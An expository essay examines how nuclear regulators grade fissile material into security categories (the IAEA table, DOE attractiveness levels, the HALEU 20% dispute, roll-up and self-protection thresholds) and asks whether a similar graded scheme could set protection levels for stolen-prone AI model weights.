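# Nuclear material categories and capability tiers as ways of grading protection for AI model weights

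## What graded protection means, and why model weights might need it

Under the graded approach, the strength of protection should match the harm that theft or misuse would cause. Nuclear regulators have worked this way for decades. They sort plutonium and uranium into categories, require the strongest security for the material that leads most directly to a bomb, and require much less for small amounts or material that is harder to use in one. AI companies and governments now face a similar choice about how strongly to protect model weights, the files of learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities.

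Protection is graded because security is expensive. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields including nuclear power and payment cards. Small firms described both the rules for classified information and those for defence contractors' computer systems as complex and never-ending, and said that a company without its own security team may give up defence work. AI developers have more money, but they are racing each other, and Mitch and colleagues warn that a company in that position may see security as something that slows it down.

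The strongest protection for weights is very expensive. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes data centres built like the sealed rooms in which US defence organisations handle classified material, with thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers cut off from outside networks. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can't easily put that model in such a room. If it runs a dozen models, it has to decide which are worth the expense and lost convenience.

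### Four parts of a graded system

Any graded system needs a property to measure, cut-off values that divide its range into classes, a set of protections for each class, and someone to assign the class.

The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, one of the regimes in the RAND study, had all four. The property was the quantity of dangerous chemicals on a site. A plant that held more than a set amount could fall under the programme. If it did, it had to write a security plan that met performance standards on matters such as deterring theft and controlling who came in. The Department of Homeland Security decided which plants were high-risk and reviewed their plans. (Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in 2023.)

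Each part can fail even if the others work. A regulator may measure the right thing but set the threshold in the wrong place. Or it may set the threshold correctly but let a company classify its own material, when the company saves money by choosing the lower class.

A graded system can also rest on a property that no instrument can measure. American rules for official secrets distinguish Confidential, Secret and Top Secret by the damage that disclosure could do, which an official has to estimate. The federal programme that approves cloud services similarly sets low, moderate and high levels according to the likely consequences of a breach. But when grading relies on judgement, two competent people can class the same document differently, and no measurement can settle the disagreement.

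Nuclear material is at the other extreme. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, generally uses three categories, from Category I, the most strategically significant, to Category III, the least. According to the NRC's *Security & Safeguards of New Fuels*, the category depends on the material's physical properties, namely its type, quantity and enrichment, and a site's security and accounting duties change with the category.

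### Fissile material, enrichment and a few kilograms

Fissile material is material that someone could use to make a nuclear explosive: plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. US law calls it special nuclear material. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a fissile atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If enough of the material is packed closely together, the reaction grows fast enough to cause an explosion.

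Natural uranium can't sustain such a reaction because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the fissile kind, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which isn't suitable. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter atoms from the heavier ones a little at a time over many stages. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use around 90%. Plutonium forms from uranium-238 in a reactor, and a chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel. Enriching uranium and producing plutonium both require large industrial plants that are hard to build and hide.

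A thief who takes the finished material skips all of that, which is why a few kilograms matter. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, judge that a modern weapon is probably beyond any group that isn't a state. But such a group might manage a crude device using information that is already public, so the main bottleneck is access to the material. The international table that sorts nuclear material on this basis starts its top category at two kilograms of plutonium, which is about the size of two hen's eggs.

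The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* (special nuclear material) ties the categories to the material's potential for direct use in a clandestine explosive, or for producing more nuclear material that could be used in one. Regulators sort the material by mass or enrichment, but they care about how much of the work of making a bomb has already been done.

### What model weights are, and what a thief gains

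A modern AI model is a very long calculation that turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern called the architecture, and predicts what text should come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them by running the model on huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting each weight to improve the predictions. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The weights store what the model learns from all of this training.

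*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the storage needed for leading models in the terabytes. To use a model, the developer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre, often in many copies to serve many customers at once. Customers usually reach the model through an API, an interface that takes in a request and sends back an answer, so they never handle the weights file, though the developer's staff may. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that collecting data and training a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. It also identifies the weights produced by the last stage of training as an attacker's most likely immediate target.

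RAND focused on weights because they combine everything that is difficult about making an advanced model, including the chips, the data and the improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights pays none of this. They still need chips to run the model and its architecture, which is a much smaller secret that they might work out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These figures are for 2024 models, but the gap between training and running costs is so wide that the exact numbers hardly matter.

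Model weights are most like fissile material in that the expensive, slow and conspicuous work comes first and its product is compact enough to steal. But a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, and can put them to use with far less further work than it takes to build a bomb from stolen material.

Someone who steals the weights also escapes the developer's control. While a model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can watch for abuse and cut off users. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief can remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. It also lists two other harms: the developer loses the product of its whole investment, and a rival country may wipe out years of technological lead.

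How a model ranks depends on which of those harms is being graded. A model that writes excellent advertising copy could be worth a fortune to a competitor but pose no danger to the public, while a small model trained on the biology of viruses could be dangerous but have little commercial value. Nuclear categories mostly avoid this problem because they grade for one outcome, a nuclear explosion. Anyone who grades weights has to decide first which harm to grade for. RAND recognised both commercial and public motives, and gave danger to public safety as one reason, though not the only one, for treating a model's weights as critical to secure.

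Open-weight models need no protection against theft, because anyone can download their weights. As RAND points out, securing particular copies has no benefit. Weights can also become public by accident. RAND cited press reports of two leaks, one of a Meta model in 2023 and one of a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, and judged that at least one of the two was among the leading models of its day. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls such a spread irreversible, and its main concern is that terrorists might use a capable model to make a biological weapon. A government can sometimes recover stolen plutonium, but no one can recall a file from every computer that has downloaded it, so the grade has to be right before the weights get out.

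### Who has compared the two fields

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four areas: the early history of a transformative technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Many of the works discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Grading nuclear material by how much protection it needs is not one of the four areas.

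When these authors look for an equivalent of fissile material, they tend to pick computer chips, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Hatz reports two weaknesses that the comparison's own proponents admit. Chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart. The second weakness is more serious for protecting weights, because restricting chips limits who can train a model but does much less about a finished model that has already left its developer's control.

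*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) examines AI as a danger to nuclear sites and does not suggest sorting model weights as regulators sort plutonium. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. The paper describes the graded approach as one of two foundations of nuclear security. The other is defence in depth, which puts several independent barriers in front of a target so that no single failure lets an attacker through. The paper grew out of workshops in 2025 at which nuclear specialists named two worst outcomes, the theft of material usable in a bomb and sabotage that releases radiation, and asked how an AI model might help someone cause either. Their main worry was that a model could piece together scattered public facts about a site and find its weak points.

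It does report a difficulty that any such scheme would face. Much of what an AI company would need to know about nuclear security is secret, and without it the company can struggle to design a test for dangerous abilities or to decide what level of ability counts as a risk. This leaves both the measured property and the cut-off in doubt, and a graded scheme needs both before it can assign protections.

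The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) wants the IAEA to update its security guidance, partly by comparing it with practice in other sectors. The current edition, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, was published in 2011.

RAND's own work comes nearest to a graded system for weights. Its 2024 study defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop, and suggested that a model's protections might in future depend on its assessed risk, though it called such assessment a "nascent field". Mitch and colleagues went further and sketched a law under which a regulator would place AI developers in three tiers according to the computing power used in training, with stricter duties in the higher tiers. Their sketch has all four parts, but they offer it as an illustration and the cut-offs as examples.

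Some critics think the comparison with nuclear materials is misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear analogy encourages false hopes about stopping the spread of models. This is a strong objection to copying a treaty, but a weaker one to graded protection, which governments also apply to things very different from nuclear weapons, such as chemicals, cloud services and secret documents. Applying graded protection to model weights only requires accepting that some weights would do more harm than others in the wrong hands, and that somebody can tell which.

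The second condition is harder to meet. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure the proportions of different isotopes and detect traces of fissile material, and that AI capabilities have "no equivalent". The owner and the inspector get the same reading from an instrument, within a known error, and that reading is a reasonably good guide to the danger. Anyone with access to a model's weights can measure the size of the file to the last byte, but size is a very poor guide to whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. Grading weights in the same way would require a measurable property that indicates danger as mass and enrichment do for uranium.

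## How the international table sorts nuclear material

A one-page table sorts nuclear material into categories based on the measurements. It appears in the IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225/Revision 5), and governments copy it into their own law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix M to Part 110* reproduces it in the American rules on nuclear exports and imports, and the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025) contain the same table for Canadian sites.

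These rows cover unirradiated material, which is not radioactive enough to hurt a thief who handles it. Spent reactor fuel has its own row.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Less than 2 kg, more than 500 g | 500 g or less, more than 15 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Less than 2 kg, more than 500 g | 500 g or less, more than 15 g |
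| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Less than 5 kg, more than 1 kg | 1 kg or less, more than 15 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | Never | 10 kg or more | Less than 10 kg, more than 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above the natural level but less than 10% | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

The masses in the uranium-235 rows count only the uranium-235, so a site has to multiply its total uranium by the enrichment to find the category. Material below the 15-gram floor falls outside the three categories, and Canada applies only some general duties to it, which every nuclear licensee has.

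The recommendations began as a booklet in June 1972, according to the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, and the agency issued revisions in 1977 and 1989. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, put the table into a treaty. At first the treaty mainly covered material in international transport, but an amendment in force since 2016 extends it to material that countries use and store at home. INFCIRC/225 isn't binding. Some countries that supply nuclear material make it binding on the buyer by writing it into their supply agreements, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*.

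The numbers have barely changed since. In a footnote to the 1989 revision, the IAEA recorded that several member states wanted the table reviewed as soon as possible, but the 2011 edition still has the Convention's cut-offs.

### Sorting a few holdings

Suppose a laboratory has 1.9 kilograms of separated plutonium. That is Category II, and another 100 grams would make it Category I.

A fresh fuel assembly for an ordinary power reactor might hold 450 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.5%. That includes about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, four times the Category I threshold for highly enriched uranium. But the assembly is only Category III, because its enrichment puts it in the bottom row, where III is the highest category. A warehouse with a hundred such assemblies is Category III for the same reason.

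A batch of uranium containing six kilograms of uranium-235 is Category I at 21% enrichment, when it weighs about 29 kilograms, but Category III at 19%, when it weighs about 32 kilograms. The less enriched batch is two categories lower even though it contains the same amount of uranium-235, weighs only three kilograms more and would not be much harder for a thief to use. With 12 kilograms of uranium-235, the same change in enrichment lowers the batch by only one category, from Category I to Category II.

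Any cut-off creates a jump like this, and people plan around it. In a 2024 *Science* article, *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues report that most designers of new reactors who need richer fuel favour 19.75% enrichment. More uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design, so designers go as close to the 20% cut-off as they can. An AI company would have a similar reason to stop training just short of a threshold that required expensive security.

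### What each category triggers

Annex I of the Convention sets out how to protect each category of material stored during an international shipment. Category III material needs only to be stored in an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance, by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few entry points. For Category I material, the state must also restrict access to people whose trustworthiness it has checked, and the guards must be in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack.

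During transport, the three categories have only two levels of protection. Categories II and III both require advance arrangements between sender, receiver and carrier, and Category I also requires escorts who watch the shipment constantly.

The US Department of Energy, which keeps plutonium and uranium for weapons, builds the grading into the layout of its sites. Category III material can stay in an area with restricted entry. Category II material needs a protected area, with a guarded perimeter and sensors to detect intruders. Category I material goes into a material access area inside the protected area, so a thief has to cross both boundaries to reach it and cross both again to leave with it. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with Category I material. Two authorised people must be present, each able to notice if the other does something wrong.

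The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023) also grades record-keeping, requiring sites to account more strictly for material whose loss would have more serious consequences. At Category I and II sites, the staff who keep the accounts can't work under the managers who run operations, which makes it harder for an insider to take material and hide the loss.

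Kemp and colleagues write that Category II protection is meant to detect a theft early, and Category I protection is meant to prevent it. Early detection is useful for uranium because a thief still has to move it, hide it and turn it into a weapon, and the police may find it first. It is much less useful for model weights, because nobody can recover the copies. Weights dangerous enough to protect at all would therefore need more prevention than Category II gives to uranium.

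### Where the numbers come from

The physical starting point is the critical mass, the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. For a bare metal sphere, it is about 10 kilograms for plutonium, 15 for uranium-233 and 50 for weapons-grade uranium. A layer around the sphere that reflects escaping neutrons back into it can cut these amounts by half or more. Uranium-233's critical mass is much closer to plutonium's than to uranium-235's, and the table gives uranium-233 the same cut-offs as plutonium.

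The Category I cut-offs are well below both the critical masses and the IAEA's "significant quantities", which are 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for material lost in manufacture, which helps explain why the plutonium figure is higher than the roughly six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

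The IAEA uses significant quantities in its safeguards, the inspections that check whether a government has diverted material from peaceful uses. The table is for physical protection, the security each government arranges to keep out thieves. Category I begins at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium, so a thief who could only get at Category II holdings would need at least five successful thefts to collect a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kilograms) and at least six to collect one of highly enriched uranium (25 kilograms of uranium-235).

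The right size for that margin depends on how skilled the bomb-maker might be and how many thefts someone could carry out before the authorities noticed. Setting it is a matter of judgement, so the exact figure of two kilograms doesn't come from an experiment.

The rows also contain judgements. Weapons-grade plutonium is no more than 7% plutonium-240, while plutonium from power reactors is usually 19% or more, and the extra plutonium-240 makes it harder to build a reliable bomb. The table puts both in the same row and leaves out only plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, explains the similar rule in IAEA safeguards as a policy position. In theory someone could make an explosive from any grade of plutonium, though its yield might be unpredictable.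 The paper raises the possibility of separate classes for plutonium that is more or less attractive for weapons.

The top uranium row is just as broad. Five kilograms of uranium-235 is Category I whether it is in about 5 kilograms of weapons-grade metal or 24 kilograms of uranium enriched to 21%. The metal is a fair fraction of what a bomb needs, but the 21% uranium is a very small fraction, because a bare sphere at that enrichment needs several hundred kilograms of uranium to reach a critical mass. The table's requirements are strict relative to the danger just above 20% enrichment and lenient just below it.

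The effort of enrichment doesn't explain the 20% line either, because it doesn't jump at that point. DFAT calculated the separation work needed to enrich 5,640 kilograms of natural uranium to various levels. Enriching it to 93% yields 25 kilograms, about one significant quantity. Reaching 3.6%, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, takes 64% of the work needed to reach 93%. Reaching 19.9% takes 90% of that work, and reaching 40% takes 95%.

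The remaining question is whether someone could use the uranium in a bomb without enriching it further. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as "direct-use" material. It aims to detect the diversion of fresh stocks of this material within a month, compared with a year for less enriched uranium. DFAT noted that a device is possible in theory from about 10% enrichment, although it would be harder to design, less predictable and generally less powerful. It asked whether uranium should have an intermediate class or a different threshold.

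### The dispute over 20%

High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, is uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. For decades it went mostly into research reactors, which need little of it. Many of the power reactors that companies now want to build would each need hundreds or thousands of kilograms. The international table would place all of it in Category II at most.

Kemp and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, and that American officials once understood this. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission, drawing on work by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% was not usable in weapons in any quantity. Between 10% and 20%, it had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The commission therefore allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20%, but limited the quantity. After a new study in the 1960s, it wrote domestic security rules that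 exempted uranium below 20% in any quantity, and the NRC adopted 20% as its own lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in 1979.

The reasons for dropping the quantity limit are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several research reactors at once. They suggest regulators also listened to an industry panel that expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel, which would have made HALEU a minor worry. If that is right, the 20% line was a reasonable simplification for how people used the material at the time.

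The technical case depends on a formula from the wartime bomb project. A bomb assembles more uranium than it needs for a chain reaction. The reaction heats the metal, which expands until so many neutrons escape that the reaction stops. The energy released depends on the uranium's radius at the start, its radius when the reaction stops, and how fast the reaction grows in between. The formula also requires constants that come from secret weapons tests. Kemp and colleagues approximated these constants from unclassified systems.

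They found that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon. A bomb made with between several hundred and about 1,000 kilograms of 19.75% HALEU could match or exceed the 15-kiloton yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Uranium is so dense that 1,000 kilograms would form a ball only 46 centimetres across, and they argue that the complete bomb might fit in a delivery van or a boat.

Uranium-238 complicates bomb design because it gives off stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Kemp and colleagues answer that bombs made with plutonium from power reactors have worked, even though its neutron rate is about 300 times that of 15% HALEU when each is scaled to its critical mass. They also cite J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10% enrichment.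 Since the exact constants are secret, his testimony may be better evidence than the published calculation.

They propose limiting power-reactor fuel to enrichment levels below 10% to 12%, or else putting security-relevant quantities of more highly enriched fuel in Category I. They also ask for a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent reviewers.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied to Kemp and colleagues in an open letter. It said that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that turning the material into a working bomb would be very complex and for some fuels impossible. It argued that the United States should not redefine weapons-usable uranium on its own. It also objected that Kemp and colleagues had called for a study but had already stated its conclusion.

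That last complaint is fair. The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from reactors that mostly held too little HALEU for a bomb, while the dispute is about reactors that would hold enough. The argument against acting alone is a better objection to a new limit on fuel than to stronger guarding. INFCIRC/225 is a set of recommendations, and a country can protect its own HALEU more strictly without stopping others from following them.

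Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the technical argument unconvincing in several respects. They want the maximum enrichment set by weighing the risk against the benefit of useful reactors, and they think Kemp and colleagues almost ignored what a lower limit would cost. Kemp and colleagues did say, in one sentence with a citation, that many designs could go ahead at 10% to 12% enrichment with modest economic consequences.

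The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and for stopping their spread, gave the first official response. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) took no side on the 20% line. She listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors, and said the agency was finalising plans for a study by the National Academies. She added that reports of this kind are largely classified. Maize reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that the nuclear industry was resisting the idea of an independent study.

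In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Edwin Lyman (2025) proposed a more specific change. Lyman, one of the *Science* co-authors, works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises nuclear security. He would keep the 20% line and fill the empty Category I cell in the row below it, starting at about 20 kilograms of contained uranium-235, or roughly 100 kilograms of HALEU at 19.75%. Research reactors with small amounts could keep their current protection, while most of the planned power reactors would need the strictest level. The Category I cut-off would still jump at the 20% line, from 5 kilograms above it to 20 below, but a large enough stock would now fall in Category I even if it were enriched to just under 20%.

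The NNSA has been helping to supply the fuel. Its *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from the nonproliferation office, reports a shipment of 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan to the United States in March 2026. At 10% to 20% enrichment, the shipment contains 170 to 340 kilograms of uranium-235. That is at least eight times Lyman's proposed cut-off, and the international table puts it in Category II. The newsletter presents HALEU as good for nonproliferation because it reduces reliance on weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. That is true for a research reactor that switches from weapons-grade fuel, but not for a new power reactor that would otherwise run on uranium enriched to 5%.

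The clearest sign that officials are reconsidering the risk of HALEU came in June 2026, in a proposed rule meant mainly to cut costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed changes across its security regulations, which the commission expects to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemned most of the plan but called one part a "bright spot". The group says the commission now recognises that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed and would require owners to protect it more strongly against theft. The commission took comments until 27 July. If it adopts that part, American sites will have to guard HALEU more heavily, though the international table will still have no Category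 I for it.

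## How the form of the material and combined holdings change its category

NRC staff objected in 2009 that grading nuclear material by type and quantity ignores the form it is in. *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking*, the paper in which they asked the agency's commissioners for permission to change the rules, compares two lots of highly enriched uranium, each a little over five kilograms. One is solid metal, and the other consists of specks mixed into a railcar full of soil. Both lots are Category I, even though a thief could use the metal directly in a bomb but would first have to extract the uranium from the soil.

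When a nuclear plant closes for good, its owner sends contaminated soil and rubble to disposal sites, which together bury more than two million cubic feet of low-level waste a year. The fissile material in it is spread too thinly for anyone to extract at a profit, but some sites accumulate enough that the rules, read strictly, would require the guards, barriers and vaults of a Category I plant. The NRC exempts sites from these requirements if the material is evenly spread and below a set concentration. NRC staff believed the concentration limits were cautious enough, but admitted that they had no well-researched basis for judging the risk.

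### Five levels of attractiveness

The US Department of Energy dealt with the problem in the early 1980s by adding a second property, attractiveness, to its own table. It gives each form of material a level from A to E according to how readily someone could use it in a nuclear explosive, and the cut-offs for each category depend on that level. These are the department's current figures for plutonium, which also apply to uranium-233.

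| Level | Typical forms | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assembled weapons and test devices | Any amount | Never | Never |
| B | Weapon cores and other major components, metal ready for recasting | 2 kg or more | Less than 2 kg, at least 400 g | Less than 400 g, at least 200 g |
| C | Oxides, carbides, fuel assemblies, solutions of at least 25 g per litre | 6 kg or more | Less than 6 kg, at least 2 kg | Less than 2 kg, at least 400 g |
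| D | Solutions of 1 to 25 g per litre, residues that need extensive reprocessing | Never | 16 kg or more | Less than 16 kg, at least 3 kg |
| E | Highly irradiated material, solutions below 1 g per litre | Never | Never | Never |

Smaller amounts, and everything at level E, go into a Category IV that the department adds below the other three.

Five kilograms of fresh plutonium is Category I in the international table whatever its form, but in the Energy Department's table it is Category I as metal, Category II as oxide and Category III in a weak solution. The department's table is slightly stricter about small amounts of metal, putting a 450-gram piece in Category II where the international table puts it in Category III.

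The levels follow the work that remains for the thief. Wilkey and Crawford, in *Graded Safeguards*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and the Energy Department, explain the intent behind each. Level B material needs no chemistry, because a bomb-maker can melt it and cast it into shape. Level C material needs simple chemical processing to turn it into metal. Level D material needs a lot of processing, either because it is impure or because there is so little plutonium or uranium in each kilogram. (Stolen model weights can also need more or less work before they are useful, for instance if training was unfinished.)

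The uranium columns work the same way but with larger masses. Category I begins at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 for metal and 20 kilograms for level C material. The uranium columns also cover separated neptunium-237 and americium, two reactor by-products that don't appear in the international table. Weapons designers have long known that both could fuel an explosive.

Adding form to the table makes the HALEU problem worse. The Energy Department's table grades form carefully, but it puts all uranium enriched below 20% at level E, regardless of form or quantity. A tonne of 19.75% HALEU is therefore Category IV, two categories lower than in the international table.

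### Who gains from a lower level

Wilkey and Crawford call the numerical limits between levels "somewhat arbitrary". The department's guidance includes a decision tree, in which users answer questions about concentration, enrichment and radioactivity to find the level. Wilkey and Crawford think sites can depart from the tree with good reason, and they describe studies in which reviewers did so.

Two of the studies, from 1991 and 1993, dealt with reactor fuel made of uranium carbide embedded in or coated with graphite. The decision tree put this fuel at level C. The reviewers moved it to level D because a thief would have to carry off a large bulk of fuel to get enough uranium for Category I, and would have to burn away the graphite before starting chemical processing. Level D has no Category I, so no amount of this fuel could then require the strictest protection.

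A third study looked at plutonium metal in pieces of less than five grams. Metal is normally level B, but small pieces have a lot of surface for their weight, and the surface oxidises, so a thief couldn't simply melt them together into one large piece. For this reason, the pieces went down to level C.

All three decisions seem sensible, but each lowered the material's category, and the department had a practical reason to want that. The armed forces were returning weapons for dismantling, the department had no new storage facilities, and space for Category I and II material was running short. Wilkey and Crawford wrote that sites should save this space for material that needed it.

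A stronger container or a better camera can't move material to a lower attractiveness level, because attractiveness depends on the material itself. Good surveillance may justify relaxing some other protection, but it doesn't change the level. Plutonium stuck inside a plant's pipes also keeps its level, because it is hard to reach but no harder to use once someone has it.

A later Energy Department standard is looser. According to *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security* (Horowitz, 2025), a site can lower the level of a very heavy item if a thief would need special equipment to move it and the site keeps that equipment locked and alarmed. But the lock and alarm are security measures, not properties of the material. If good security can lower the grade, and the lower grade permits weaker security, the site may remove the protections that justified the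 lower grade. Wilkey and Crawford's rule is better because it avoids this problem.

### Adding unlike holdings together

A site may hold metal in one cabinet and oxide in another. Adding their weights would assume a kilogram of oxide is as useful as a kilogram of metal, but counting them separately would ignore what a thief could do with both.

The Energy Department's answer is the effective quantity. It multiplies the mass at each level by a factor and adds the results. For plutonium, the factor is 1 for level B and 1/3 for level C:

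effective quantity = level B mass + (level C mass ÷ 3)

The site then compares the total with the cut-offs for level B. Suppose it has 1.2 kilograms of plutonium as metal and 3 kilograms as oxide. Each is Category II by itself. Together they have an effective quantity of 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 kilograms, which is over the 2-kilogram cut-off, so the combined holding is Category I.

The factors match the ratios between the Category I cut-offs. Category I starts at 2 kilograms for plutonium metal and 6 for plutonium oxide, so a kilogram of oxide counts as a third of a kilogram of metal. For uranium the cut-offs are 5 and 20 kilograms, so the factor is a quarter. Level D has no factor because it has no Category I amount. The site categorizes its level D material separately and takes the higher of the two results as its category.

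The rule for adding levels B and C together has a gap for small amounts of level B material. A site adds them only if its level B material would be at least Category III by itself, which for plutonium means 200 grams. A site with 190 grams of plutonium metal and 5.9 kilograms of plutonium as oxide therefore doesn't add them, and its holding is Category II. With another 10 grams of metal, the site does add them, and the effective quantity of 0.2 + 1.97, or about 2.17 kilograms, makes the holding Category I.

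A site works out the category for plutonium and uranium separately, and the stricter result governs. A vault with 1.9 kilograms of plutonium metal and 4.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium metal is Category II, although each amount is within 100 grams of the Category I threshold. The department wrote conversion factors for metal and oxide, but its table has none for converting uranium amounts into plutonium equivalents.

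### Roll-up

The effective quantity allows for differences in form. Roll-up accounts for distance through a check on whether someone could gather several small holdings into an amount of a higher category. If a site has four rooms that each contain 600 grams of plutonium metal, each room is Category II, but a thief who emptied all four would have 2.4 kilograms, a Category I amount.

Energy Department sites must assume that a thief could gather material from every room unless they can show otherwise. They test this assumption against the design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. If the analysis shows that such attackers could empty three of the four rooms but could not credibly reach the fourth, the most they could gather is 1.8 kilograms, and the site can apply Category II requirements to its accounting. The burden of proof belongs on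 the site because the site saves money if attackers can't reach every room.

Roll-up also means that grading is continuous, because bringing more material into a room can raise its category. The accounts must be current enough to show, before any move, whether it would take the room over its limit. The same principle applies to small items. The department normally requires accounts for plutonium from one gram upwards, but if a room contains many smaller items that could add up to a gram, the site must account for them too.

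For material in transit, timing matters as well as distance. Only the Energy Department's own transport office can ship Category I material within the United States. According to the NRC staff, commercial shipments of it ended around 1986, when companies worked out that it was cheaper to make more journeys with smaller loads, each in a lower category, even though the total amount shipped was the same. The NRC therefore schedules Category II shipments of highly enriched uranium so that the total on the road at any moment stays below a Category I amount. A gang could still rob two shipments months apart, but the police would already be looking for it by the time of the second robbery.

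Normally a large plant's most dangerous material, or its total stock, determines the security of the whole site. Horowitz suggests that the plant might instead protect separate vaults differently. It could keep a dedicated armed force for one vault and rely on outside police to recover more dilute material from another, if the barriers around the second vault delay a thief for long enough. The plant would have to show, with exercises and simulations, that the two arrangements work together.

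### Self-protection, and fuel that cools

Some nuclear material is so radioactive that handling it would injure a thief. Regulators call it self-protecting and require less security for it. Since 1969, American rules have set the threshold at 100 rem (a unit of radiation dose) per hour at three feet. The international table has almost the same threshold and lets fuel above it drop one category. Several American research reactors depend on this. Their highly enriched fuel would be Category I if fresh, but they keep it radioactive enough to count as Category II.

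The figure of 100 rem per hour has a weak basis. The Atomic Energy Commission took it from a draft safety standard for controlling entry to areas of very high radiation, and judged, using simple scenarios of covert theft, that it would deter thieves. By 2009 the NRC staff had an analysis showing that it takes 5,000 to 10,000 rem to incapacitate a person within minutes. At 100 rem per hour, someone standing three feet away would need 50 hours to receive the lower dose.

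A thief would be closer than three feet and would absorb radiation faster, so the staff thought a tenfold increase, to 1,000 rem per hour, could be reasonable. They didn't ask the commissioners to make the change. Even at the higher rate, someone three feet away would take five hours to reach 5,000 rem. The 1969 threshold may still deter someone who wants to stay healthy, but it wouldn't physically stop an attacker who accepts the dose.

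Six years later the staff proposed 5,000 rad per hour at one metre. A rad is practically equal to a rem here, so this was 50 times the existing threshold. Horowitz cites a 2005 study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which found that 10,000 rad per hour would incapacitate a person in about half an hour. A robbery can take less time than that, so even a very high threshold might not stop a quick one.

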